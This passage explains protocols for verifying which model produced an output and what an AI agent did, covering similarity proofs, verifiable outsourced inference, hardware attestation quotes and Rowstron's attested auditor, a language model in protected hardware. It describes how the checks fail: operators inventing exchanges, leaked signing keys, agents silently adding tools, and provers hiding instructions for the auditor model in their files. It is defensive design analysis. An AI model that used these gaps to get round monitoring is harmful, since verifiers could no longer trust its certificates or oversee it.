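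Zhou uses such a proof to show that two texts reach a required CharMatch score without revealing the texts. This proves only that the texts are similar, not that the declared model wrote either of them. An operator that supplies both texts can write an action by hand, present a copy as the replayed answer, and prove a perfect score.

Other protocols suit a client who wants to check a rented model while using it. In *Maverick* (2026), the server multiplies the matrices and the client performs the remaining operations, such as attention. The client checks the server's products after each token or all at once at the end.

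*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) splits the work of running a model between two servers. As long as the servers don't collude, neither learns anything about the client's questions, and the client can check the answer even if both cheat. The check uses information that the model's owner has published alongside the weights. For Llama 2-70B, the client stores 179 megabytes, compared with the 140 gigabytes needed to run the model locally. The servers do no more work than ordinary use of the model requires.

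When these protocols are used with an agent, the client is whoever runs the harness, usually the operator. The operator learns that its provider used the right model, but a customer who distrusts the operator gets no such assurance, because the operator could have invented the whole exchange. The protocols therefore suit people who run their own agents on rented servers.

### What the hardware signs

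A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a processor that keeps a program's memory out of reach of the machine's owner. When the program starts, the hardware computes a hash of its initial memory, called a *measurement*. *Attestation* is a signed statement of this measurement. In Rowstron's *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), the program also creates a pair of keys, and the hardware signs

$$\mathrm{Quote}=\mathrm{Sign}_{\mathrm{HW}}\big(M\,\|\,PK\,\|\,T\,\|\,A\big)$$

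where $M$ is the measurement, $PK$ the program's public key, $T$ a ticket with the terms of the session and $A$ the program's network address. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares $M$ with the measurement of the published program. It can then attribute anything signed with the matching private key to that program, because the key never leaves the protected memory.

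Hardware attestation requires no equations or integer version of the model, so the model can use its ordinary arithmetic. A closed provider can also keep its weights secret. Xia and colleagues describe the method as fast, but the verifier has to trust the manufacturer. According to Song, that includes trusting the manufacturer's root keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. An operator that owns the machine can also attack it physically. If it extracts a signing key, it can issue valid quotes for programs that never ran. The method also requires particular chips, and Song notes that it doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

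Someone also has to read the program, because a measurement identifies the code but doesn't show that it does what its developer claims. The measurement also may not change when an agent acquires new tools. Zhou warns that an attested agent can add tools silently, so a verifier who has checked the program may not know that the agent later loaded a payment tool. The harness would have to include its list of tools in what it signs.

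Attestation doesn't show that inputs are genuine either, so an attested agent given invented supplier quotes would process them correctly and sign the result. Grigor and colleagues reduce this problem by having a program in protected hardware fetch the data itself, so the operator can't alter it in transit. They recommend this for public sources such as price feeds, where it has less overhead than a notarised session.

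An attestation quote is self-contained because checking it requires no further answer from the operator, and anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check it. But if a signing key leaks in 2029, whoever has it can produce quotes that appear to date from 2026, so real quotes from 2026 may lose their value as evidence. To guard against this, an operator should publish each quote's hash immediately in a record it can't later edit.

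### An auditor inside protected hardware

Rowstron uses attestation to let an outsider question an organisation about private data. The prover holds the data, and the verifier wants to know something about them. Between the two is an auditor, a program in protected hardware that uses a language model to read the data and answer the verifier's questions. An audit proceeds as follows:

1. The prover signs a ticket that limits the session, for example to 40 questions and 50 requests for data per question, and starts the auditor. The hardware signs a quote for it.
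2. The prover hashes every file, signs the list of hashes and sends it to the auditor. The hash of this list starts a chain that will record every request and reply.
3. The verifier checks the quote and asks a question. It may base each question on the previous answers.
4. The auditor requests files from the prover and stops the audit if any file doesn't match the list.
5. The auditor answers only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and issues a signed certificate for the answer.

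To make a certificate, the prover and then the auditor sign

$$\sigma=\mathrm{Sign}_{\mathrm{prover}}\big(H_k\,\|\,V\,\|\,T_a\,\|\,c\big),\qquad \Gamma=\mathrm{Sign}_{\mathrm{auditor}}\big(\sigma\,\|\,Q\big)$$

where $H_k$ is the latest hash in the chain, $V$ the answer, $T_a$ a token containing the hardware's quote, $c$ the number of questions so far and $Q$ the question. A third party who has these values can check both signatures and the quote without taking part in the audit. The result of a private, interactive examination thus becomes evidence for others.

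Rowstron tested the system on code from 21 computer science papers, asking about five properties such as whether the code implemented the system in the paper. As a control, the auditor also received code from the wrong papers, and Rowstron reports that it distinguished this from the matching code. The same method could examine an agent's trace, for example to check whether the agent emailed anyone outside an approved list. The auditor could read all 200 steps of the trace, but 40 answers with four possible values each would reveal at most 80 bits to the verifier. By contrast, if each step includes the full history before it, opening even ten random steps usually reveals most of the run.

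The certificate shows that the auditor reached an answer but doesn't show that the answer is right. The prover can hide instructions to the language model in its files, and Rowstron concedes that the auditor can't avoid reading them. The chain preserves evidence of such an attack, but the prover normally keeps the detailed record private, so the attack may be discovered only if a court orders the prover to disclose that record.

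Small open language models can run inside the protected hardware, but for harder questions the auditor sends data to an outside provider such as OpenAI or Google, and the quote doesn't cover what happens there. In the prototype, the prover helps choose the model that examines it, because it supplies the access key for the outside model it prefers.

The prover also has some control over which certificates exist, because the auditor's certificate includes the prover's signature on the answer, and the prover can refuse to sign an unfavourable one. Counting the questions reveals such gaps, as numbering the runs does, but it doesn't reveal a session that the prover abandoned and restarted with different files. Detecting that requires the prover to commit to the file list before the first session, and someone to count the sessions.
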